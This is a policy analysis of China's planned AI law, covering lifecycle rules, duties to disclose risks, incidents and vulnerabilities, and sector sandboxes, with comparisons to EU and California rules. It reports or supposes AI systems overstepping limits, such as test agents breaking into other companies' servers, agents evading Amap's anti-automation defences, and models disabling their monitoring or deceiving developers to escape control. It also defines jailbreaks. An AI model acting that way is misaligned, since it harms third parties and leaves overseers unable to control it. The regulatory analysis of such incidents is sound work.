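The plan's scope could narrow before it becomes law, as happened with an earlier attempt to regulate development. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that covered everything from development to the provision of services. The final version, published three months later, exempted development that does not lead to a public service. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025) describes an abrupt turn towards innovation in that version.

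The table shows what rules covering the full AI lifecycle would have to settle at each stage and compares this with the five binding AI rules now in force.

| Stage | Questions for a lifecycle rule | Reach of the five current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where does the data come from, and should any dangerous material be removed? | Partial: duties on sources and labelling, for providers of public services |
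| Training | When must developers check for new abilities, and when must they pause? | None |
| Testing before release | Who runs the tests, how isolated must they be, and can people stop the model? | Partial: security assessment of some public services, but no required test of human control |
| Internal use | What may the model access inside the company, and who watches it? | None |
| Release | Which results must regulators see before launch? | Covered for many public services, through assessment and filing |
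| Operation | How must the company log, correct and interrupt the system? | Covered in part, mainly for content, labels and users |
| Upgrade | Which changes require a new assessment? | Partial, with the clearest duties for human-like services |
| Withdrawal | What happens to users, data, parameters and copies? | Partial: notice to users and cancellation of filings, but no duty concerning the parameters |

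The clearest gaps are in training and internal use, the stages at which the OpenAI incident took place. The ethics measures can require a review before some research starts, but the committee that approves a project may not learn what the model becomes able to do months later.

Withdrawing a model is difficult because a company can close a chatbot and cancel its filing but keep the parameters on a server, where staff could run the model again. A rule could require the company to secure or delete the parameters, but for an open-weight model it could do little more than require a public warning.

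"Lifecycle" may also have a much more modest meaning. Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS researcher who favours patience, told Legal Daily in July that China had already built the beginnings of a risk control system covering the "full cycle" of AI. Zhi wanted to fill gaps concerning data flows, intellectual property and the division of responsibility. If officials share this view, the new standards may mostly organise existing duties by stage and not cover internal models. A draft that applied to models before they were offered to the public would rule this reading out.

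### The Chinese wording and the English reports

The English-language coverage put more emphasis on safety. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary drawing on Bloomberg, presents the plan as a set of safety rules. But Caixin's English headline referred to faster work on "comprehensive AI legislation", which is closer to Wang's words. "Development to deployment" summarizes Wang's principle fairly, but it omits withdrawal, which "lifecycle" would normally include.

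AiSeek and Caixin differ more on data and computing power. AiSeek describes both as subjects that the rules would oversee. In Caixin's Chinese text, the legislation would secure or guarantee (保障) them and regulate (规范) key uses. The 15th Five-Year Plan similarly has a chapter on the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. A law of this kind might help companies obtain data and chips as well as restrict what they do with them, whereas a reader of the English summary would probably expect mainly restrictions.

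ifeng's version lies somewhere between the two. It puts Wang's words in quotation marks, but they differ from Caixin's in several places and leave out "foundational and comprehensive". ifeng credits American media in its headline, so the quotation is probably a translation of Bloomberg's English back into Chinese. It is better evidence of what Bloomberg reported than of the words Wang used.

Chinese commentators also saw the measures as a way to encourage innovation. In the business newspaper's commentary, Fu groups the lifecycle standards and sandboxes with policies that lower the cost of innovation. On this view, they keep a minimum level of safety while leaving companies room to make mistakes. Wang's remarks support both Bloomberg's focus on dangers and the newspaper's focus on a better business environment.

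### Whether Wang mentioned loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, does not appear in Wang's remarks as reported by Xinhua, Caixin, 央广网 or Beijing News. ifeng uses it when describing OpenAI's models, and calls keeping AI under human control a test for the whole world. Both passages are ifeng's own words. AiSeek also links the plan to fears that AI could "escape human control", without attributing the link to Wang. On this evidence, the references to losing control of AI came from the press.

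Wang concluded from the year's AI security incidents that no single company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone, so countries should cooperate. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) has the full passage. In the reported remarks, Wang did not give the incidents as the reason for the new law. Xinhua introduces the legislation with the milder point that society broadly agrees AI brings both opportunities and risks.

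Other officials had been more direct. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. The second was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning traditional approaches to safety and that "extreme loss-of-control risks" were emerging, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The others were technical weaknesses, fast-changing applications, misuse and the risk of "technological hegemony". Wang Ruomeng could therefore have used the term "loss of control" in public two months later.

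In the reported remarks, Wang did not give loss of control as the motive for the legislation, so headlines that present the plan mainly as a response to that risk go beyond those remarks. The NDRC may still have been concerned about it. Wang had spoken in July of ensuring that people control AI, and an economic planner at an event about growth had little reason to dwell on extreme risks. The legislation may also have several motives, because many departments will shape it.

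### Whether the plan is among the most comprehensive

Both ifeng and AiSeek repeat the description of the plan as among the most comprehensive in the world. ifeng does not say whose view this is. AiSeek notes that the description gives no criteria for comparison, which is a serious weakness because a plan can be broad in several ways.

The description is reasonable in terms of the range of subjects. Wang's remarks covered data, computing power, algorithms, safety, ethics, jobs, mental health and international cooperation, and few AI laws deal with all of these. But several of them are matters of social or industrial policy, and counting everything officials promise would make almost any government's AI programme look comprehensive.

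The European Union is well ahead of China in legal force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding statute with prohibited uses, duties for high-risk systems and for developers of general-purpose models, named regulators and large fines. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a set level. China's announcement has no equivalent of any of these yet. In 2024 徐 and 张 compared the two systems and found five weaknesses in China's approach, including unclear regulators, rigid methods and incomplete rules on which activities Chinese law covers. Wang's call for better coordination addresses the problem of unclear regulators only in general terms.

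China could still go further than Europe on development if its law fully covered training runs and internal agents. The EU act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have some duties before then. Elsewhere, the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, and Russia's lower house passed an AI bill the same month, according to 植德.

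Even the scholars' drafts of 2023 and 2024 are more complete than the announcement, since they contain definitions, procedures and fines.

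## The planned duty to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities

Wang Ruomeng's remarks on disclosure take up one sentence of a long answer, and they are softer than the word "duty" suggests. Wang said the state "will push" (将推动) developers and operators to become more aware of risk management, disclose safety risks promptly (及时披露), and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative (主动上报). National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) gives the Chinese wording and is the fullest press record of the remarks.

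Chinese laws usually create a duty with the word 应当 ("shall"), which is missing here. The context also suggests encouragement rather than a duty. Wang divided the work on AI safety into four tasks and put legislation under the one on rules. Disclosure came under the task on shared responsibility, next to self-discipline pacts for trade associations and more learning materials for the public. ifeng reported that companies "need to" disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which makes the plan sound more settled than it was.

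ifeng also merged Wang's two verbs. 披露 means to make something known, often to outsiders such as customers or investors, while 上报 means to send information up to a higher authority. Read literally, companies would tell a fairly wide audience about risks but report incidents and vulnerabilities to the government. Wang did not say which office would receive the reports, how soon companies would have to send them, or what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

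A binding rule could still follow, because China already requires much of this disclosure for ordinary computer networks. The existing duties apply mainly to companies that run networks or supply products. Wang also named developers, so a new rule could apply to a laboratory before it has any customers.

### What companies must already report, and to whom

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads web pages for its users. If hidden text on a page can trick the agent into sending out passwords, the agent has a vulnerability. If a criminal uses the trick to steal passwords, that is an incident. The chance that the company's next model will be better at hacking and ignore its limits is a risk. A deadline is hardest to set for the risk, because it has no victims yet and may have no fix.

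The table shows the main duties that Chinese law already imposes, outside the AI rules.

| | To the authorities | To users or victims | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes, if it is a security flaw in a product or service | Yes, for the same flaws | No general duty |
| Incident | Yes, within one to four hours if it is large enough | Yes, when it harms people's or companies' rights | No general duty |
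| Vulnerability | Yes, within two days, for the product's maker | Yes, if users need to act | Restricted until there is a fix |

The entries on risk come from the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025. A company that finds "security defects, vulnerabilities or other risks" in its product or service must immediately take remedial action, tell users and report to the authorities. If the problem endangers national security or the public interest, the company must report it within 24 hours. This is the closest existing duty to the one Wang described for risks, but it concerns products and services that a company supplies, so it probably would not cover a worrying result from a test of an unreleased model.

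"Safety risk" would also need a definition. According to 钛媒体, the risks a CAC official listed in September ranged from unreliable output to extreme loss of control and "technological hegemony". No company could usefully file a report on technological hegemony. A workable rule would name specific findings, such as a model disabling its monitoring or continuing to work after an order to stop.

### The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities

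The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued China's rules on hardware and software vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's NVDB platform within two days. The report covers the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical features, danger and reach. The company must also repair the flaw promptly and tell users who need to install an update. If the flaw is in a supplier's component, the company must tell the supplier immediately.

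The two days start when the company learns of the flaw, whether or not it has a fix, so the ministry often hears about flaws that attackers could still use.

Independent researchers have no such deadline. The rules encourage them to report flaws to the platform, but they may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not release programs designed to exploit it. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. This exception allows them to tell Microsoft about a flaw in its own software. Microsoft recently credited a flaw to "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai", as ifanr's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱* (2026) reports. Chen is a well-known Chinese security researcher who has since joined the company that makes GLM.

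The authorities have sometimes expected more than the text plainly requires. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform, although the company had not made the software. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first recognised how serious the flaw was.

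On 10 November 2026, a week after Wang spoke, NVDB and 17 other platforms that collect vulnerabilities signed a self-discipline code. According to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026), the code's 18 articles cover the platforms' registration and users, and how they collect, assess, handle and publish flaws. The code is the sort of pact Wang wanted from trade associations, though the 第一财经 report doesn't connect it to the NDRC's plan. It binds the platforms that signed it and adds no duty for AI developers.

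The 2021 rules fit some AI flaws better than others. An agent app is software, so a bug that lets a stranger read its memory is an ordinary vulnerability. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is harder to classify because it exploits how the model responds, often without any faulty code. A developer may be able to make a jailbreak work less often but not eliminate it. Users constantly find new ones, so if each counted as a vulnerability, a developer could face a new two-day deadline almost every day.

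A government office that took in every suspected flaw in every Chinese model would probably need to limit submissions or set a rule on which flaws are serious enough to report. In August 2026 Apple limited how many vulnerabilities an outside researcher could submit at once because a surge of AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to 智通财经's *AI“制造”漏洞洪流压垮审核链* (2026).

### Deadlines and thresholds for incidents

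China's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties come from earlier laws, chiefly the three on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures add detail, including deadlines that depend on whose network is affected. The CAC sets out the deadlines in a question-and-answer document, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025).

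| Operator of the affected network | Who receives the report | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The authority that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government body or its affiliate | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Any other operator | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours |

Officials also have deadlines for reporting the two most serious levels of incident. A provincial branch must inform the national CAC within an hour, and an infrastructure authority must do so within half an hour.

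The measures require a report, and the deadlines apply, only when an incident reaches "relatively large", the second-lowest of four levels. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than one million people's personal information. A direct economic loss above 5 million yuan also meets the threshold.

An incident must also have caused harm, so a near miss would not count. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the term covers events that damage networks, systems, data or business applications and have negative effects on the nation, society and the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error or a software defect, so an AI system could cause an incident.

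According to CBL Translations' English text of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator that does not yet know the cause of an incident can first report the systems involved, what happened, the scale and how it has responded, then send the rest within 24 hours. The rest includes a preliminary analysis of the cause, leads on possible attackers and the vulnerabilities they used. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must report its causes, the harm, who was responsible and what the operator learned.

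The measures leave ordinary penalties to other laws. They call for heavier punishment if late, missing or false reporting leads to serious harm. They allow a lighter penalty or none for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. Since January 2026, the highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law for failing to protect a network has been 10 million yuan, 50 times the largest fine in any of the five AI rules.

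Ministries can add their own requirements. *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, the industry ministry's trial emergency plan, covers data incidents in industry, telecommunications and related fields. Its definition of a data incident includes illegally obtaining or using data in a way that harms an organisation's rights. This fits better than the CAC's wording when a runaway agent copies another company's files.

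### TC260's emergency guide for AI

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, applied this system to AI in a practice guide on emergency response, published on 22 September 2025. The guide is voluntary and mainly for companies that provide AI services. AI Safety in China describes its three types of incident:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including cases in which a model explains how to hack a system or steal data.
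- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or flooding a service with so many requests that it stops working.

The guide assigns each incident one of four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The newsletter's summary of the guide gives no examples for the two lower levels.

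Companies following the guide form response teams, hold drills and monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters. When an incident occurs, they classify it, contain it (for instance, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and notify regulators if it is significant. Afterwards they review the incident and update their plans.

According to the newsletter, the guide does not mention loss of control. Its cyberattack category mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so an attack by an AI agent on someone else does not fit well. If a model secretly switched off its own monitoring in a laboratory, the incident could rank at the bottom of the severity scale because it might have caused no loss or social harm, even though the developer would have good reason to be alarmed. TC260 described such behaviour in its safety framework a year later, but the 2025 guide has no instructions for reporting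 it.

### A test agent enters another company's server

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The test network should be cut off from the internet, but someone has left a connection open. Overnight, the model guesses a weak password, enters the server of a delivery company in Chengdu and copies 400 customer records. An engineer notices in the morning and stops the test. The example resembles the Anthropic cases of 2026.

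| Rule | Does it apply? | Who must report, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| The five AI rules | No, because the model does not serve the public | Nobody |
| 2021 vulnerability rules | No, because a weak password is not a flaw in a product | Nobody |
| Incident reporting measures | The leak is far below the threshold | Nobody |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, for the leaked records | The delivery company, immediately after it finds out |
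| Duty to report suspected crimes to the police | Probably for the delivery company, unclear for the laboratory | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |
| TC260's emergency guide | Voluntary, and a poor fit | Nobody is obliged to |

The clearest duty thus falls on the delivery company, which may not know that anything happened. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, it must notify the authorities of a leak of any size, and it must tell the customers unless its countermeasures effectively prevent harm to them. The laboratory knows what happened but has no clear duty to tell the delivery company or the CAC.

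The incident measures would not require the laboratory to report, because an incident involving only 400 records is too small. Even for a larger incident, the duty would be unclear. A regulator could argue that the laboratory operates a network and that a fault in its set-up caused harm, but the measures focus on damage to an operator's own systems and do not plainly require a company to report harm it has caused to another company's systems.

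The police route is also uncertain, because Chinese criminal law generally punishes breaking into computer systems and taking data only when it is intentional, and nobody at the laboratory intended the intrusion. To the delivery company, the intrusion would look like a crime by an unknown attacker, but the laboratory would consider it an accident.

Other rules would apply if the facts were different. If the agent had copied the records of two million people, the delivery company would have four hours to report after learning of the leak. If the agent had entered a power company's control system and caused a serious enough failure, the deadline would be one hour. If it had used an unknown flaw in commercial software, the software's maker would have two days to report after learning of the flaw. The laboratory could also report the flaw, but would be required to only if the software was its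 own.

The gap is wider if the server is abroad. The incident measures cover operators that build or run networks in China or use them to provide services, so a foreign victim with no Chinese business would have no duty under them. Unless the laboratory volunteered the information, Beijing might have nothing to pass on through the incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed to set up.

A short rule could close most of the gap. If a developer's AI system entered someone else's system without permission, the developer would have to tell the owner and the CAC within a fixed time of discovering it, however little damage the AI did. Such a rule would fit Wang's wording but is not promised in it.

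### Reporting rules in the European Union and California

The EU and California have reporting rules specifically for advanced AI models. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

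| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
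| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 |
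| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

China's incident deadlines are much shorter. Four hours is enough to tell officials that a service has failed or a database has leaked, but rarely enough to establish why a model behaved as it did. The code of practice allows for this with updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. China's system of an early notice followed by a full analysis could also work for AI, provided officials did not treat the notice as a finding of fault.

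The Hangzhou example might not be reportable under either foreign law. The code comes closest to covering it, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. But a company could argue that a breach of 400 records is not serious, or that the Act does not cover a model it has never put on the market. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law's deception category would apply only if the agent had misled the laboratory to escape its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception.

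SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This duty applies before any incident and covers internal use, a stage that China's five AI rules do not cover. It is the closest foreign counterpart to Wang's phrase about disclosing risks promptly, although the summaries go to the state government rather than to the public.

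### Attackers, spies and silent companies

One objection to a disclosure duty is that it shows attackers which flaws to exploit. After the Log4Shell flaw became widely known in December 2021, attacks spread across the internet within hours, before most users had updated their software. The usual answer, which the 2021 rules already follow, is to tell the maker and the authorities first and the public after there is a fix.

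This answer is weaker for open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair every copy. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, users might never learn of some flaws. A better rule would let a developer warn users without explaining the attack, for instance by telling them not to connect the model to email or payment systems until further notice.

Sending unpatched flaws to the government is itself risky, because intelligence agencies could use them for hacking. Foreign researchers have made this criticism of the 2021 rules. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how information from the industry ministry's platform reaches bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* suggested that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of previously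 unknown flaws by hackers based in China.

There is clearer evidence of an opportunity to exploit reported flaws than of their actual use. Microsoft inferred the connection from timing, and the increase could have had other causes, such as better-funded hacking teams. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that a public vulnerability database run by the security ministry was slower to publish the most dangerous flaws. In one case, a hacking group that the company linked to China used a flaw during the delay.

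China's defenders can reply that the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to use such information only to protect cybersecurity, and that other governments collect it too. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report unpatched flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already using. China's duty covers every flaw a maker learns of in its product. Copying the EU limit or keeping the reports away from intelligence agencies would lower the risk of misuse, but neither measure appears in Wang's reported remarks.

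The problem would grow if the new duty covered AI models. Companies around the world run Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government could learn of a weakness in one of them before its foreign users did. Wang also wants countries to coordinate their notices about vulnerabilities, according to Sina Finance. But the 2021 rules bar Chinese researchers from giving unpublished details to a foreign safety institute unless it made the product, so coordinating before publication would require an exception.

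Companies may also choose not to report incidents. A report can bring an investigation, bad publicity and lost customers, while an incident that nobody else has noticed is easy to hide. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, concealed a 2016 theft of data on 57 million users and drivers for about a year, despite laws that required it to notify many of the victims. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation, which probably made other executives more careful.

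Leniency can encourage reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, except for accidents and crimes. The system has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report when it is safe to do so. It is weaker evidence that companies will, because they have shareholders and competitors to consider. China's incident measures already offer some leniency, but companies cannot count on it because officials decide case by case.

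Companies may fail to report an intrusion because they have not noticed it, as happened at some of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered. In October 2026 outside researchers found that AI agents running on Tencent Cloud had tried to get past the anti-automation defences of the mapping service Amap. ifanr describes more than 2,600 attempts in ten days to obtain data about a zoo entrance in Chengdu. Current reporting deadlines would have made little difference, because each attempt was trivial and nobody was required to count them together. Regulators would learn more about such behaviour if they also accepted reports from outside researchers and required developers to keep logs that someone else could check.

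## The planned sector-by-sector regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators watch a product in a trial small enough to limit the damage, rather than learning from incident reports after it has gone wrong. According to ifeng, Wang Ruomeng promised sandboxes for individual sectors to give companies more room for trial and error. That account does not specify any sector, responsible agency or starting date, and Caixin's report of the same remarks does not mention sandboxes.

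Two sentences after its passage on sandboxes, the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for legislation on biomedicine, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy. These would be natural places to start the sandboxes, but Wang did not confirm any of them.

### How a sandbox works

Since 2022, Chinese rules on online medical care have banned using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Suppose a company has built a system that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs and wants to show that the system is safe enough for an exception.

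The company applies to enter the sandbox. The regulator checks that the product is new, that an existing rule blocks it, that it is ready for real patients and that the company could pay for any harm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a financial technology sandbox in 2016 that became a model for many others. It received 146 applications for its first two rounds and accepted 50.

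The regulator next limits users and time, which protects patients but also makes rare failures hard to find. It might allow 500 adult patients at two hospitals for six months, and only renewals of drugs they already take. If each patient renews once a month, the trial produces 3,000 renewals. A system that makes a dangerous mistake once in every 2,000 renewals would have about a 22% chance of finishing the trial without one. If the mistake happened once in 100,000 renewals, the trial would have only a 3% chance of revealing it.

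A regulator's power to relax a rule depends on the rule's legal rank. A ministry can make exceptions to its own rules, but not to a law such as the Personal Information Protection Law. The NPC and its Standing Committee can suspend parts of a law in a set area for a set period. A new AI law could let regulators grant certain exceptions without needing a separate legislative decision for each trial.

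During the trial, the company keeps logs and reports errors. A doctor might approve every renewal at first, then only a sample. The regulator needs the power to stop the trial at once, and the hospitals need enough staff to take over if the trial stops.

If the system harms a patient, a sandbox usually protects the company from some regulatory penalties but not from having to pay compensation. Insurance can cover part of that risk. China's 2021 rules on road tests of automated vehicles, for example, require accident insurance or a guarantee of at least 5 million yuan per vehicle.

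At the end of a sandbox trial, the regulator can grant full approval, extend the trial or make the company withdraw the product. It may also change the rule for everyone. Withdrawal needs planning because users may rely on the product. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes how ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ended its personalised companions when the rules on human-like services took effect. Users had three months to move their data to a sister app before Doubao deleted it. Doubao's companions were an ordinary commercial service, but a sandbox trial of a similar product would need the same kind of exit plan.

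### Trigger-based regulation in the Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan calls for the government to "explore" sandbox regulation (沙盒监管), trigger-based regulation (触发式监管) and other new methods to give new kinds of business quick and convenient market access. The passage is in the chapter on emerging and future industries. The section on AI governance mentions neither method, although it calls for managing uses of technology by grade. Sandboxes therefore entered the plan mainly as a way to get new products to market.

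Under trigger-based regulation, officials mostly leave a business alone until it meets a condition set in advance, such as a certain number of users, a series of complaints or an accident. They then inspect it or impose further duties. The user thresholds for new security assessments of human-like services already work this way. A sandbox works in the opposite order, starting with tight limits and loosening them if the trial goes well.

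*Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Communist Party's propaganda department, presents sandbox and trigger-based regulation as a way to avoid an old regulatory dilemma. According to *“沙盒监管”、触发式监管：新型监管怎么管？* (2026), strict regulation stifles an industry, while loose regulation causes officials to lose control of it (失控).

Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT who lectured the Politburo in January 2026, wants to use both methods for AI. 第一财经's *中国加紧筹建世界人工智能合作组织* (祝, 2026) quotes his reasons, which are to lower compliance costs, leave room for mistakes and corrections in young technologies, and let the market know what to expect.

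A trigger works well if officials can measure the condition and harm grows gradually. User numbers work well as a trigger for emotional dependence on chatbots because more users usually mean more people at risk. They are a poor trigger for loss of control, since a model with no users can break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's research model did. A better trigger might be a high score on a hacking test, or the first time a model tries to switch off its monitoring.

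### China's national trials

China has run several trials that resemble a sandbox, but they have given companies very different freedoms.

| Scheme | Start | What companies could do | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank's fintech sandbox | December 2019, in Beijing | Offer new financial technology to real customers | More than 100 projects by 2022; some of the first finished testing in 2021 |
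| Market regulator's vehicle safety sandbox | April 2022 | Put new vehicle technology through in-depth safety tests | Number of finished tests unconfirmed |
| National pilot for automated vehicles | November 2023 | Seek approval for cars that drive themselves in some conditions, then use them on public roads | Nine groups of companies chosen in June 2024; two car models approved in December 2025 |
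| Test platform for human-like AI services | July 2026, when the rules took effect | Test products voluntarily | No finished projects known |

Projects in the central bank's sandbox still had to comply with existing law, and technology companies still had to work with a licensed institution to offer financial services. The central bank mainly added public scrutiny and a managed trial. For each project, the companies published a description of the product, its risks, a way to complain, plans for compensating customers and an exit plan. The first six projects, announced in January 2020, included a system that let shopkeepers take card payments on a phone.

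The vehicle safety sandbox, by contrast, covers technology in vehicles already on the market and helps manufacturers find defects that ordinary tests might miss. The market regulator and four other bodies set out five stages: application, assessment, testing, reporting and exit. The sandbox is more like a safety investigation than a shortcut to approval, and its design would suit AI systems that keep changing after release.

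The automated vehicle pilot shows that a careful trial can be slow. Regulators gave the first approvals two years after its launch, to a Changan car in Chongqing and an Arcfox car in Beijing. The Changan car could drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour in congested traffic, and the Arcfox at up to 80 on certain roads. Designated companies, not private owners, were to run the cars at first. The regulators could set such narrow conditions because they knew where the cars would be and could recognise a crash.

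Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, treat automated driving and financial AI as examples of a broader Chinese method in which local experiments develop into national standards. They also recommend writing AI legislation in phases. This method of local experimentation fits Wang Ruomeng's promise to sum up China's experience before building the main structure of AI law. But it can produce good national rules only if local officials record failures as carefully as successes and share both.

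The draft rules of December 2025 already included the platform for human-like services. Providers can test services on it, but the final measures give them no exemption for doing so. A provider that tests a companion chatbot there still has to complete its security assessment and filing.

### Local sandboxes for AI

Cities and districts have gone further. In June 2026 Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, introduced "sandbox approval" for products that existing rules do not cover or do not fit. According to Hua Ling's 2026 report for *Science and Technology Daily*, *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展*, officials check a company's credit record, intellectual property, technical stability and ability to control risks. They supervise the trial throughout, and a company that passes the final check receives a regular business licence.

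Yizhuang began with commercial performances by robots and digital humans. Its officials can treat these performers as cast members, so organisers can apply for a permit. The content must pass a review, a safety officer must attend, and organisers must keep data and report to the authorities in real time. These precautions are sensible for a robot on a stage, but they are little guide to how regulators would supervise a medical or financial agent.

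Guangzhou puts one-person companies into its sandbox automatically, without an application. According to Yang Jinhui (2026), in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒*, a commentary in *Economic Daily*, the sandbox period normally lasts a year and officials do not punish a first offence. They visit premises only to follow up complaints or leads, or during special inspections. This in effect combines a sandbox with trigger-based regulation. The scheme saves small companies time, but regulators learn less from it than from Yizhuang's because they do not choose the products and seldom see them in use.

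Yang's main complaint is that passing a trial in one place does not give a company access to the rest of the country. Some provinces recognise each other's results through separate agreements, but a company may have to repeat the trial elsewhere. Yang proposes national rules on entry, operation and exit, with extra rules for each field, and wants every province to accept a successful result. This would spare companies from repeating trials, but an error by the most lenient local regulator could then affect the whole country, so common entry and testing standards should come before mutual recognition.

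### Sandboxes in the European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, set up alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move it to 2 August 2027, so even a binding deadline has not produced a complete network quickly.

A company entering an EU sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority, which gives guidance and can stop the trial if it finds serious risks that the company cannot reduce. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act. At the end, it receives a report it can use when seeking approval to sell the product. Small companies based in the EU get priority and generally pay nothing to take part.

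In the EU's sandboxes, the company remains liable for harm to other people. Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, criticizes the system for not reducing this liability, and for its unclear incentives and incomplete rules on data. The EU's choice on liability is easier to defend than a reduction would be, because someone injured by an experimental product may never have agreed to take part in the trial, and a company that does not have to pay has less reason to be careful. Zhang also advises China to set goals for each sector and clear rules for leaving a sandbox. Wang's promise matches the advice on sectors, but the reports of it do not mention rules for leaving.

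Britain's sandbox has produced some of the best evidence on what companies gain from taking part. The FCA could give an admitted company a restricted licence, individual guidance, a waiver of some FCA rules or a letter promising not to take enforcement action if the company met agreed conditions. Many tests lasted about six months. Each company needed safeguards for its customers and a plan for ending the test early.

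*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, examines how entering the sandbox affected companies' funding. Because the FCA admitted companies in rounds, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that entered later and those that never took part. Entry raised the capital a company obtained over the next two years by about 15%, and its probability of raising capital by about 50%. Smaller and younger companies benefited more, probably because investors had known less about them.

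This is good evidence that a sandbox helps start-ups raise money, though the FCA chose the companies, and comparing different rounds may not remove every effect of that choice. It is not evidence that their products were safer, because investors may pay more for a company that looks likely to get a licence, whatever happens to its customers. A study of safety would have to compare losses, complaints or injuries per customer inside and outside the sandbox. If Chinese officials count only investment and approved products, they could judge an unsafe sandbox a success.

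### Legal and technical sandboxes

Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools a program can reach. A regulatory sandbox instead limits what a company may do. A company could test a medical agent with a regulator's permission on a poorly isolated server, or test a dangerous model in strong isolation without any regulator knowing.

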